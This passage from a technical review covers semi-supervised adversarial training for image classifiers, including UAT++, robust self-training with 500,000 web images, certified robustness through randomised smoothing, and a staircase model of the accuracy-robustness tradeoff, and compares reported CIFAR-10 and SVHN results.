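$$L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\,|\,x'\big)$$

This is the usual adversarial training loss on a larger set of images, some with wrong labels. Carmon and colleagues use the TRADES loss instead.

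UAT++ adds the two losses together. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled and unlabelled images, with pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD against its label or pseudo-label.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between the attacked prediction and the label or pseudo-label.
4. Add λ times the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the attacked one, with λ = 5. The same attacked image serves both terms, which saves a second attack.
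5. Update the network, holding the clean predictions in the divergence constant.

### One image under each loss

Suppose that there are three classes. The network's prediction for a clean image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and for the attacked copy it is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), so the attack has changed the answer from class 1 to class 2. The moving-target loss is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.10$$

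This sum does not depend on the true class. If the image belongs to class 2, the clean prediction was wrong, but the loss still pulls the attacked prediction back towards that wrong prediction.

The fixed-target loss depends on the pseudo-label. On the same attacked copy, it is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for pseudo-label 1 and −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for pseudo-label 2. With pseudo-label 2, a competent attacker would choose another perturbation, because this one makes class 2 more likely and so lowers the loss from 1.20 on the original image to 0.69. The UAT++ loss for pseudo-label 1 is 1.20 + 5 × 0.10, or about 1.71.

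The losses also push on the network with different force. For both of them, the gradient with respect to the network's raw class scores equals the attacked prediction minus the target:

| Target | Gradient on the three scores |
|---|---|
| Moving, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Fixed, class 1 | (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Fixed, class 2 | (0.3, −0.5, 0.2) |

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the gradient. The moving target therefore raises the score for class 1 gently and stops once the attacked prediction matches the clean one. Pseudo-label 1 raises that score 3.5 times as strongly and continues until the probability of class 1 reaches 1. Pseudo-label 2 lowers the score, which helps if the teacher is right and the student is wrong, and does harm otherwise.

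Like the smoothness loss, the moving-target loss is zero for a network that gives the same prediction for every image. The stop-gradient makes this solution harder to reach but does not rule it out. In UAT-OT, only the labelled images tie the network's outputs to the right classes. Fixed pseudo-labels do this on every image, so if the three classes are equally common, a constant prediction cannot bring the average fixed-target loss below ln 3, or about 1.10.

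### Results with few labels

Uesato and colleagues gave each method 4,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. The methods that use unlabelled images also had 32,000 of them on CIFAR-10 and 60,000 on SVHN. The comparison includes an "oracle", a network that trains on the same images with all the true labels. The networks were wide residual networks of depth 28, with width 8 for CIFAR-10 and width 2 for SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

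| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Virtual adversarial training | about 39% | about 81% |
| UAT-OT | about 45% | about 83% |
| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Oracle (36,000 and 61,000 labels) | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The virtual adversarial training in this table is an adapted version that takes a single step of size ε within the pixel budget. UAT-OT differs mainly in using a stronger attack, which added about 6 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, where the budget is much smaller, the one-step version still achieved most of the possible gain.

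UAT-FT did clearly better than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. The two performed about equally when there were few, and also on SVHN. UAT++ beat both. Fixed targets probably did better on CIFAR-10 because the teacher is trained in the ordinary way and so classifies clean images more accurately than a network under adversarial training, which means its pseudo-labels contain information that the student's own predictions lack. Networks trained with UAT-FT eventually resisted attacks on nearly 100% of their training images, while those trained with UAT-OT or UAT++ stayed below 80%, so the moving-target term strongly limits overfitting.

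The paper states that UAT++ captured 97.6% and 97.9% of the improvement that the oracle got from the additional images. These percentages match the ratios of the final accuracies (54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2), which give UAT++ credit for robustness that the labelled images alone already provided. The share of the improvement is

$$\frac{54.1-32.5}{55.5-32.5} \approx 94\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{84.4-66.0}{86.2-66.0} \approx 91\%$$

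The gap between UAT and the oracle widens with fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, with the same 32,000 unlabelled images, UAT reached 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. Later work narrows this gap by using better teachers.

All these figures come from the 20-step attack, and UAT++ networks may be unusually hard to fool with attacks of this type. Croce and Hein tested a larger UAT++ network, trained with all 50,000 labels and 200,000 web images, at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy under one of their PGD variants was 62.0% when the attack could aim for any wrong class, and 56.3% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn. For the RST network, the same two attacks gave accuracies only 1.1 points apart. Nobody has published AutoAttack figures for the low-label networks in the table, so the gap between UAT++ and the oracle could be larger than it appears.

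### How wrong the pseudo-labels can be

With 4,000 labels, a teacher makes many mistakes. To find out how much they cost, Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two halves. They used the first half to train teachers and the second half to train robust networks, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels. They then introduced errors among the pseudo-labels in two ways:

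- **Random errors.** They replaced a chosen share of the labels with a random wrong class.
- **Correlated errors.** They trained the teacher on anything from 500 to 20,000 images, which gave teachers with error rates between 48% and 7%. These errors fall on the images that a classifier finds difficult.

Robust accuracy barely changed as random label errors rose from 1% to 20%. With half the labels wrong, it fell by less than 10 points, and UAT-FT was still 8.0 points ahead of the best method without unlabelled images. With correlated errors, robust accuracy was roughly flat up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% UAT-FT's lead was 6.3 points. In ordinary training, by contrast, correlated errors lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points for each additional point of error.

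Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the role of the unlabelled images, which they think mainly reduce the smoothness loss. An image with the wrong label teaches the network the wrong class, but it still teaches the network to give the same answer throughout the image's neighbourhood. UAT-OT supports this explanation, since it works to some extent without pseudo-labels.

There are other reasons for the tolerance to wrong labels, however. Random errors do little harm when there are ten classes. If half the labels are wrong and the errors spread evenly, each wrong class gets under 6% of the images, so the right label is still nine times as common as any other. Correlated errors do not average out, but they probably fall on difficult images near a class boundary, where an attacker would often fool the robust network anyway.

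The study also gave the student 4,000 true labels throughout, even when its teacher had seen only 500 and had a 48% error rate. The result therefore shows that a student with a fair number of labels can do well despite a poor teacher, but not that 500 labels are enough.

### Images from the web

For images from outside CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures that web searches for 75,062 words had returned, with no human check. CIFAR-10 is itself a subset of this collection that people selected and labelled. They chose images in four steps:

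1. They kept only images whose search word was a kind of one of the ten classes, such as a breed of dog.
2. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, about a million pictures in all. An early version of the paper removed only exact duplicates, and its robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher as a result.
3. An ordinary classifier with 96.0% clean accuracy scored the remaining two million or so, and they dropped any image to which it gave a probability of 0.5 or less for the class of its search word.
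4. They took the highest-scoring 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images per class.

Searches for dogs returned half of the two million images, while searches for deer and frogs returned about 50,000. Some classes therefore had too few images for the largest set, so Uesato and colleagues repeated images in those classes.

The first test of these images used 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With 32,000 images from the 200,000 set, UAT++ reached 48.6% accuracy under the 20-step attack at ε = 8/255, about 16 points higher than TRADES on the labelled images alone. Its accuracy was 5.5 points higher still with the same number of CIFAR-10 images, which people had selected, so the web images helped less even after filtering.

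They then used all 50,000 labels. The next table gives results at ε = 8/255. The UAT++ networks have width 8, and the TRADES network has width 10.

| Training | Web images | Depth | Clean | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, reimplemented | none | 34 | 87.08% | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | none | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
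| UAT++ | 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At depth 34, the best UAT++ network beats TRADES by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted, where it beats plain adversarial training by 6.3. TRADES is the fairer comparison because UAT++ also contains a smoothness term, which must account for part of its lead over plain adversarial training. With 200,000 images, clean accuracy barely drops and is slightly higher than with TRADES.

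The final model leads TRADES by 3.7 points under MultiTargeted, but most of that lead appears only with the deeper networks. Uesato and colleagues tried these because the depth-34 network was underfitting. With so many images, its robust accuracy was low even on the training set. The table has no network of depth 106 trained without web images, so readers cannot use it to separate the effect of depth from that of the data. The final figure is reliable. Croce and Hein retested 25 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at this budget, and only one had a retested accuracy closer to its published figure.

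Increasing the set from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack by 4.4 points and clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of images that do not belong to any of the ten classes, which fits the Gaussian model. Underfitting may also have contributed, because they did not report results for a deeper network on this set. Robust self-training did well with a different selection of 500,000 images, so size alone does not explain the drop.

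### Other ways to set the target

Zhai and colleagues also used a moving target, but a hard one. At each step, they labelled the attacked copy with the network's current top class on the clean image. In the three-class example, the loss would be 1.20, the same as for a fixed pseudo-label of 1, but the target would switch to class 2 as soon as the clean prediction did. A hard target also encourages confident predictions, much as the extra term in virtual adversarial training does, because the loss reaches zero only when the network gives its top class a probability of 1.

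The results below are for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with some training images labelled and the rest treated as unlabelled. Robust accuracy is measured under a 7-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack.

| Labels | Unlabelled images used | Clean | Robust | Survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
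| 5,000 | no | 60.57% | 30.54% | 50.42% |
| 5,000 | yes | 60.46% | 33.54% | 55.47% |
| 10,000 | no | 73.79% | 37.48% | 50.79% |
| 10,000 | yes | 73.35% | 42.48% | 57.91% |
| 50,000 | none left | 85.40% | 49.99% | 58.54% |

Clean accuracy did not improve. With 10,000 labels, though, the share of correct answers that survived an attack was within a point of the fully labelled network's. The unlabelled images had almost closed the gap in smoothness, but clean accuracy was still 12 points lower, and a network cannot easily close that gap by learning from its own guesses. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a moving target improves smoothness but does little for clean accuracy.

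The gains in robust accuracy, 3 and 5 points, are small compared with UAT's. The weight on the unlabelled loss was at most 0.3, and training became hard to stabilise above 0.5. Zhai and colleagues also tried a one-step attack during training. Clean accuracy rose to 67.14% with 5,000 labels, but robust accuracy fell to 0.12%. The one-step baseline of Uesato and colleagues did not collapse like this, probably because its labelled images still went through a multi-step attack.

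Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, avoid choosing a single label. For an unlabelled image they run a separate attack for every possible class y, and obtain an adversarial loss φ(y) for each. Instead of a strict budget, the attacker pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Each class then receives a weight proportional to

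$$e^{\kappa\,\varphi(y)}$$

and the network trains on the attacked copies with these weights as soft labels. With κ = −1, the setting in most of their experiments, a class counts for more if the network can defend it well. If the attack is switched off, the weights are simply the network's own probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the example. As κ goes to minus infinity, the class with the lowest loss takes all the weight and the method becomes hard pseudo-labelling. A positive κ gives more weight to the classes that fit worst, a pessimistic choice for cases where the network's guesses are not to be trusted. On MNIST, the error jumped as soon as κ became positive.

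The method is slow because it runs one attack per class, so Najafi and colleagues also tested a faster version that considers only the most plausible classes, and it often did better. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, its lowest clean error was 17.94%, against 15.19% for virtual adversarial training and 21.62% for the same approach without unlabelled images. It also resisted attacks better than the version without them. Those tests used ℓ2 attacks and a small convolutional network, so they are weak evidence of how it would compare with UAT.

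In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) alter a labelled image in two random ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. They attack both versions using the true label, then penalise any difference between the model's predictions on the two attacked images. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. A model that gave every image the same prediction would also have zero penalty, but adversarial training on the true labels prevents this.

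The idea depends on attacks carrying information about the image. Tack and colleagues found that in 77% of successful attacks, the network's wrong answer was its second choice on the clean image, as in the three-class example. Penalising disagreement between attacked copies therefore also encourages agreement about which class an image most resembles after its own. Applying the penalty to clean copies instead lowered robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 55.18% with strong augmentation alone, 56.38% with the penalty on attacked copies and 53.11% with the penalty on clean copies.

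Most of the improvement came from augmentation. The same network without it finished at 44.86%, largely because its robust accuracy on test images fell late in training, which is known as robust overfitting. Stopping training at the best checkpoint removes much of the difference. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoint reached 47.63% with ordinary adversarial training and 49.05% with augmentation and the consistency penalty.

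Tack and colleagues used no unlabelled images, but their method is useful when labels are scarce. With only 5,000 labelled images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 41.2% accuracy under the 100-step attack. Zhai and colleagues reached 33.5% against a weaker attack with the same number of labels, although they used a larger network and the rest of the training set as unlabelled data. The two training recipes differ too much for a direct comparison, but better use of labelled images may more easily provide some of the benefit that unlabelled images bring to a weak recipe.

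## Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same web collection that Uesato and colleagues used. Their method, robust self-training (RST), gained about seven points of robust accuracy with 500,000 of these images. UAT++ lost accuracy when its unlabelled set grew to that size.

### The algorithm

In RST, a teacher first trains on the labelled images without attacks, then gives every unlabelled image a hard pseudo-label, and finally a student trains on all the images with a robust loss ℓ. With n labelled images (x, y) and m pseudo-labelled images (x̃, ỹ), the student minimises

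$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

The weight w lets the trainer favour the labelled images, which have more reliable labels and certainly belong to the task. On CIFAR-10, each batch contains 128 labelled and 128 unlabelled images. Since there are ten times as many unlabelled images overall, this amounts to w = 0.1.

Any robust loss can serve as ℓ. Carmon and colleagues chose TRADES and set a weight of 6 on its stability term, which is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images.

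This choice of loss is the main difference from UAT-FT. UAT-FT trains the student to predict the pseudo-label on the attacked copy, while RST trains it to do so on the clean image and uses the attacked copy only in the stability term. Uesato and colleagues call the two methods nearly equivalent.

| Method | Class term applies to | Stability term | Attack works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT-FT | attacked copy | none | pseudo-label |
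| UAT++ | attacked copy | weight 5 | pseudo-label |
| RST | clean image | weight 6 | clean prediction |

For the earlier image with clean prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and attacked prediction (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the KL divergence is 0.10, so the stability term in RST is about 0.61. The class term is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for pseudo-label 1 and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for pseudo-label 2, which gives totals of about 1.31 and 1.82. The stability term is the same in both cases because neither the attack nor the divergence depends on the pseudo-label. A wrong pseudo-label therefore distorts only the class term in RST, whereas in UAT-FT it also misdirects the attack towards the input where the wrong class is least likely.

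### Choosing the images

Most pictures in the web collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and their search words are a poor guide to their content. Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words and trained a classifier to recognise suitable images:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 training set and added an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10". It consisted of a million random images from the collection whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.
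2. They trained a WRN-28-10 on these eleven classes. They stopped early, when it began to get worse at telling CIFAR-10 images from the rest. At that point it was right 93.8% of the time.
3. They removed every image that lay within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255 of any CIFAR-10 test image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 remaining images that the classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence.

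Step 3 used a loose threshold for removing images that resembled test images. An image has 3,072 values, so the threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 36 out of 255 per value. The step left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million images, removing over a thousand for every test image. Most of the removed images were probably not copies, but the loose threshold makes it unlikely that test images leaked into training.

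Many of the supposed frog and deer images in the selected set show something else, and Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90 to 95% of the set is relevant. They chose not to tune the selection further, partly because some irrelevant images make the experiment more realistic. The pseudo-labels came from a separate teacher, an ordinary WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

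### Results on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues tested the student with a PGD attack tuned to lower its accuracy as far as possible. The attack used 40 steps of size 0.01 and five random restarts. Using 20 restarts lowered the accuracy by only another 0.2 points. The table gives results under the tuned attack at ε = 8/255, for models trained with all 50,000 labels.

| Training | Network | Unlabelled images | Clean | Tuned PGD |
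|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published model | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, retrained | WRN-28-10 | none | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

RST beats the published TRADES model by 7.1 points, although RST's network is slightly smaller. It beats the retrained model by 8.4 points, and this is the better comparison because both models use the same network. Ordinary self-training, which uses the same images and pseudo-labels but no attacks, raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points over the teacher but gave no robustness. The unlabelled images therefore improve robustness only when combined with a robust loss.

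The extra images help partly by preventing robust overfitting. Without them, robust accuracy on test images fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising, and the retrained model reached 54.1% only because Carmon and colleagues kept its best checkpoint. The RST student showed no such decline. Altering the labelled images more heavily did not bring the same benefit. Under the same attack, a WRN-28-10 reached 51.2% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 47.4% with AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions, both lower than the retrained model's 54.1%.

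The released RST model has held up well under stronger attacks. Croce and Hein measured 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, about 3 points below the published figure, and RobustBench, a public library of robust models, lists the same result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lowered the accuracy only slightly further, to 59.38%, with an automatically assembled combination of attacks. Under AutoAttack, RST's lead over the published TRADES model shrinks from 7.1 to about 6.5 points.

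Larger networks benefit at least as much. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10, using the TRADES loss and all 50,000 labels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 57.20% without unlabelled images and 65.88% with the 500,000 images from RST.

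### Pseudo-labels against true labels

SVHN allows a comparison between pseudo-labels and true labels, which is impossible in the CIFAR-10 experiment because nobody has labelled the web images. Carmon and colleagues treated SVHN's 73,000 core training images as labelled and hid the labels of the 531,000 extra images. They then trained a WRN-16-8 on the core set alone, on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra images, and on both sets with the true labels. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255, because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results, and attacked the models using a tuned PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts.

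| Training data | Clean | Tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The pseudo-labels added 10.7 points, 96% of the 11.1 that the true labels would have added. This is strong evidence that the inputs matter more than the labels, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher had learned from 73,000 labels, and the extra images are easier than the test images, so only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about teachers that make many mistakes.

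The teacher had 96.6% clean accuracy. Ordinary self-training on the extra images raised this to 97.1%, while ordinary training with their true labels raised it to 98.2%. Pseudo-labels gave less than a third of the gain from true labels in ordinary training, but nearly all of it in robust training. The few wrong pseudo-labels matter much more in ordinary training, where the aim is to correct the teacher's remaining mistakes, than in robust training, where the aim is to make its answers stable.

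### A guarantee against every attack

All the figures so far depend on the attack used, so a stronger attack could in principle erase the gain. Carmon and colleagues therefore also tested a version of RST whose robustness can be proved. It relies on randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into another classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

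Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that such a classifier resists every sufficiently small change. If f gives the top class on a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change of ℓ2 length below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.96, r is about 0.44. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the two clouds overlap so much that the majority cannot change. In practice p has to be estimated. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

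The classifier f must give consistent answers under noise, so the training loss changes accordingly. In place of the worst-case input, the stability term uses random noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

This is called stability training. Each step takes much less compute than in adversarial training because it doesn't involve computing an attack. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within that radius alters the prediction. Any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value falls within this radius, so the guarantee also covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

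| Dataset and network | Training data | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 50,000 labelled | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | plus 500,000 with pseudo-labels | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| SVHN, WRN-16-8 | 73,000 labelled | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| SVHN, WRN-16-8 | plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 93.2% | 69.7% |
| SVHN, WRN-16-8 | plus 531,000 with true labels | 93.6% | 70.0% |

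On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images added 3 to 5 points across the range of radii. The best earlier guarantee at 2/255 was almost the same, at 63.6%, but it came from an ensemble with only 64.1% clean accuracy. On SVHN, training with pseudo-labels again came within half a point of training with the true labels. Gradient masking cannot explain these gains because they were measured without an attack.

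### What the pseudo-labels add

The stability term needs no labels, so one could drop the pseudo-labels and apply only this term to the unlabelled images, as in virtual adversarial training but with a PGD attack. Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 this way with the same 50,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images. It reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy under the tuned PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points higher than that of the retrained TRADES model, compared with a gain of 8.4 points for RST.

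Of the images that each network classifies correctly, the share it still classifies correctly under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) is 64% for the retrained TRADES model, 68% with the stability term alone, and 70% with RST. The stability term provides most of this improvement without any pseudo-labels, but it slightly lowers clean accuracy, while RST raises it by more than 5 points. Zhai and colleagues saw the same pattern with their moving targets.

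Carmon and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the teacher being more accurate on clean images than any robust student. This probably also explains UAT-FT's lead over UAT-OT. The explanation fits the figures, but no experiment tests it directly.

The extra term that rewards confident predictions, which had helped virtual adversarial training, reduced robust accuracy here. On a smaller network, a WRN-40-2, robust accuracy under the tuned attack was 52.1% without unlabelled images and 53.6% with the stability term alone. It dropped to 43.4% with a confidence weight of 0.6 and to 15.4% with a weight of 3. The stop-gradient made no difference on this network, whereas Uesato and colleagues had found that training collapsed without it. These findings may differ because the two groups weighted the unlabelled images differently and used different settings.

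### How much data, how relevant, and how many labels

Carmon and colleagues varied the amount of unlabelled data by training a separate WRN-28-10 on each of several nested random subsets of their 500,000 images, together with all 50,000 labelled images. With 100,000 unlabelled images, the gain over the published TRADES model was about half as large as with 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. This trend is uncertain, however, because they used the same training settings for every subset. With 40,000 unlabelled images, their model did worse than TRADES, which they attributed to settings that did not suit so small a set.

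They varied relevance by replacing part of the 500,000 images with random ones from the web collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. The network was a WRN-40-2, and the baseline was the same network without unlabelled images, at 52.1% under the tuned PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Results were as follows:

- With about 80% of the original selection, the gain was close to the full one.
- With 50%, there was still a noticeable gain.
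- With only random images, the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy did not fall below the baseline.

Stability training was more sensitive. Its certified accuracy fell below the baseline when 20% or less of the selection remained.

These results roughly agree with the two-cloud model, in which m points are equivalent to α²m relevant points if a share α of them is relevant. The 500,000 images are then equivalent to 320,000 relevant images at α = 0.8 and 125,000 at α = 0.5. Based on the subset experiment, 125,000 images should give a little over half the gain. The agreement can only be approximate because the two experiments used different networks and the original selection was not fully relevant either.

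For the last experiment, Carmon and colleagues hid most of the CIFAR-10 labels. They trained a teacher on the remaining labelled images and added the images without labels to the 500,000 from the web. With 8,000 labels, the WRN-28-10 student matched the published TRADES model, which used 50,000 labels, in robust accuracy (55.4% under the tuned attack at ε = 8/255). With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was about 2 points lower. The students with few labels were also slightly more accurate on clean images than their own teachers.

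These figures could be too low, because a teacher that also learned from the unlabelled images would make fewer mistakes. They could also be too high, because the classifier that selected the web images had trained on all 50,000 labels, so the student benefited indirectly from labels that were supposed to be hidden. Carmon and colleagues argue that a slightly worse selection would change little, given the results on relevance. But they did not test a classifier trained on only 2,000 labels, which might select much worse images.

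### Why RST gained where UAT++ lost

UAT++ trained with 500,000 web images was less robust to the MultiTargeted attack than TRADES trained without any web images. The table compares this UAT++ run with RST. Both used all 50,000 labels and gave the labelled and unlabelled images equal weight overall.

| | RST | UAT++ |
|---|---|---|
| Class term applies to | clean image | attacked copy |
| Candidate images | 65.8 million, any search word | about 2 million, matching search words |
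| Classes with too few images | filled with wrong images | filled with repeated images |
| Batch, labelled + unlabelled | 128 + 128 | 512 + 4,096 |
| Network | WRN-28-10 | WRN-34-8 |
| Clean accuracy | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| 20-step PGD, ε = 8/255 | 63.1% | 58.0% |

With so many differences, Carmon and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which loss was better. Gowal and colleagues later tested some of the differences separately. They trained WRN-28-10 networks with all 50,000 labels and measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with a mixture of MultiTargeted and the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

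The first comparison tested two losses on the 500,000 RST images. The TRADES loss gave 59.45% robust and 88.36% clean accuracy, while UAT-FT, which is plain adversarial training on the pseudo-labels, gave 58.41% and 90.93%. Without unlabelled images, robust accuracy was 51.91% with TRADES and 50.80% with plain adversarial training. Both losses gained about 7.5 points from the extra images, so applying the classification term to the attacked copy of each image does not by itself make 500,000 unlabelled images harmful. The comparison did not include the full UAT++ loss, which adds a stability term to UAT-FT.

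Gowal and colleagues also selected new images with an ordinary ten-class classifier and no search words, then trained with the UAT-FT loss. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. RST's success therefore did not depend on the eleventh class or on keeping the set small. They interpret the last figure as a sign that additional images become less relevant, but the drop of 0.23 points is smaller than the standard deviation between identical runs, which was 0.25.

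Uesato and colleagues blamed irrelevant images for the drop in performance with UAT++, but did not test this directly. In the relevance experiment with RST, even 500,000 random images did not push the student below its baseline. It is therefore doubtful that irrelevant images are the whole explanation, unless UAT++ is far more sensitive to them than RST.

Two other explanations remain open. Relying on search words led to repeated images in the rarer classes. Repeats would make the set less varied, though it isn't obvious why they would make it worse than a smaller one. The training procedure may also have caused the drop, since it left UAT++ underfitting its larger sets. Uesato and colleagues report that a shorter learning-rate schedule alone improved plain adversarial training by about 3 points, so unsuitable settings could account for a good part of the drop. RST's failure with 40,000 images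 may have had a similar cause. Neither group trained UAT++ on the RST images, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the method.

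## Why robust training costs clean accuracy, and what unlabelled inputs change

Even with 500,000 unlabelled images, robust self-training left a WRN-28-10 almost 7 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary self-training. Robust training may lose accuracy because it has too little data, in which case more unlabelled images should eventually eliminate the loss. Or accuracy and robustness may conflict, so that even unlimited data would leave a gap. Simple models exist for both explanations.

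### Fitting a staircase

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a curve-fitting problem in which one curve is both accurate and robust, yet robust training on few points raises the clean error. The true curve is a staircase that rounds x to the nearest whole number. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a small share δ lie ε above or below one. For each whole number i, the attacker may move an input between i − ε, i and i + ε. The true value is the same at all three, so an attack never changes the right answer.

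The learner fits a smooth curve f by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\int f''(t)^2\,dt$$

where the second term penalises bending. Robust training replaces each squared error with the largest one among the three positions. Both problems are convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain any difference between the two curves.

Suppose that the sample contains only the whole numbers 0 to 4, without noise:

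1. Ordinary training finds the straight line f(x) = x, which fits every point without bending. The line is also right at every whole number outside the sample. It is wrong by ε on the few inputs beside the steps, so its clean error is only δε². Under attack, its error is ε² on every input.
2. Robust training has to give the same value at all three positions of each step. The curve therefore has to be nearly flat at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and climb steeply in between.
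3. Beyond the last step, the cheapest continuation is a straight one. The ordinary line keeps rising and predicts 9 at x = 9. The robust curve leaves the last step almost flat, so it predicts about 4 and has a squared error of about 25.

Gaps inside the sample cause smaller errors of the same kind. If the sample contains the steps at 4 and 8 but none between them, the robust curve is almost flat at both ends of the gap. For small ε, its value at x = 5 is about 4.6, while the straight line gives exactly the right value there.

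The follow-up paper *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that robust training can increase clean error by an arbitrarily large factor compared with ordinary training. In a family of staircases where the number of labelled points grows in proportion to the number of steps, this factor grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

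More data removes the harm because it leaves no gaps in the sample. In the 2019 simulations, robust training fitted a poor curve with 40 points, but with 25,000 points, which covered every step, it almost recovered the true staircase. With that much data, it also had lower clean error than standard training, because it learns the correct values beside each step even when the sample doesn't yet include those inputs.

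The extra points do not need labels, because the straight line already gives the right value at every whole number and the robust learner lacks only the positions of the missing steps. Robust self-training therefore uses the line as the teacher to label the unlabelled inputs, and the student fits a flat step around each one. The teacher is slightly wrong on inputs beside a step, but these are rare. With 1,000 unlabelled points, the student's clean error was close to that of ordinary training, and its robust error was lower than with either ordinary or robust training on the labelled points alone.

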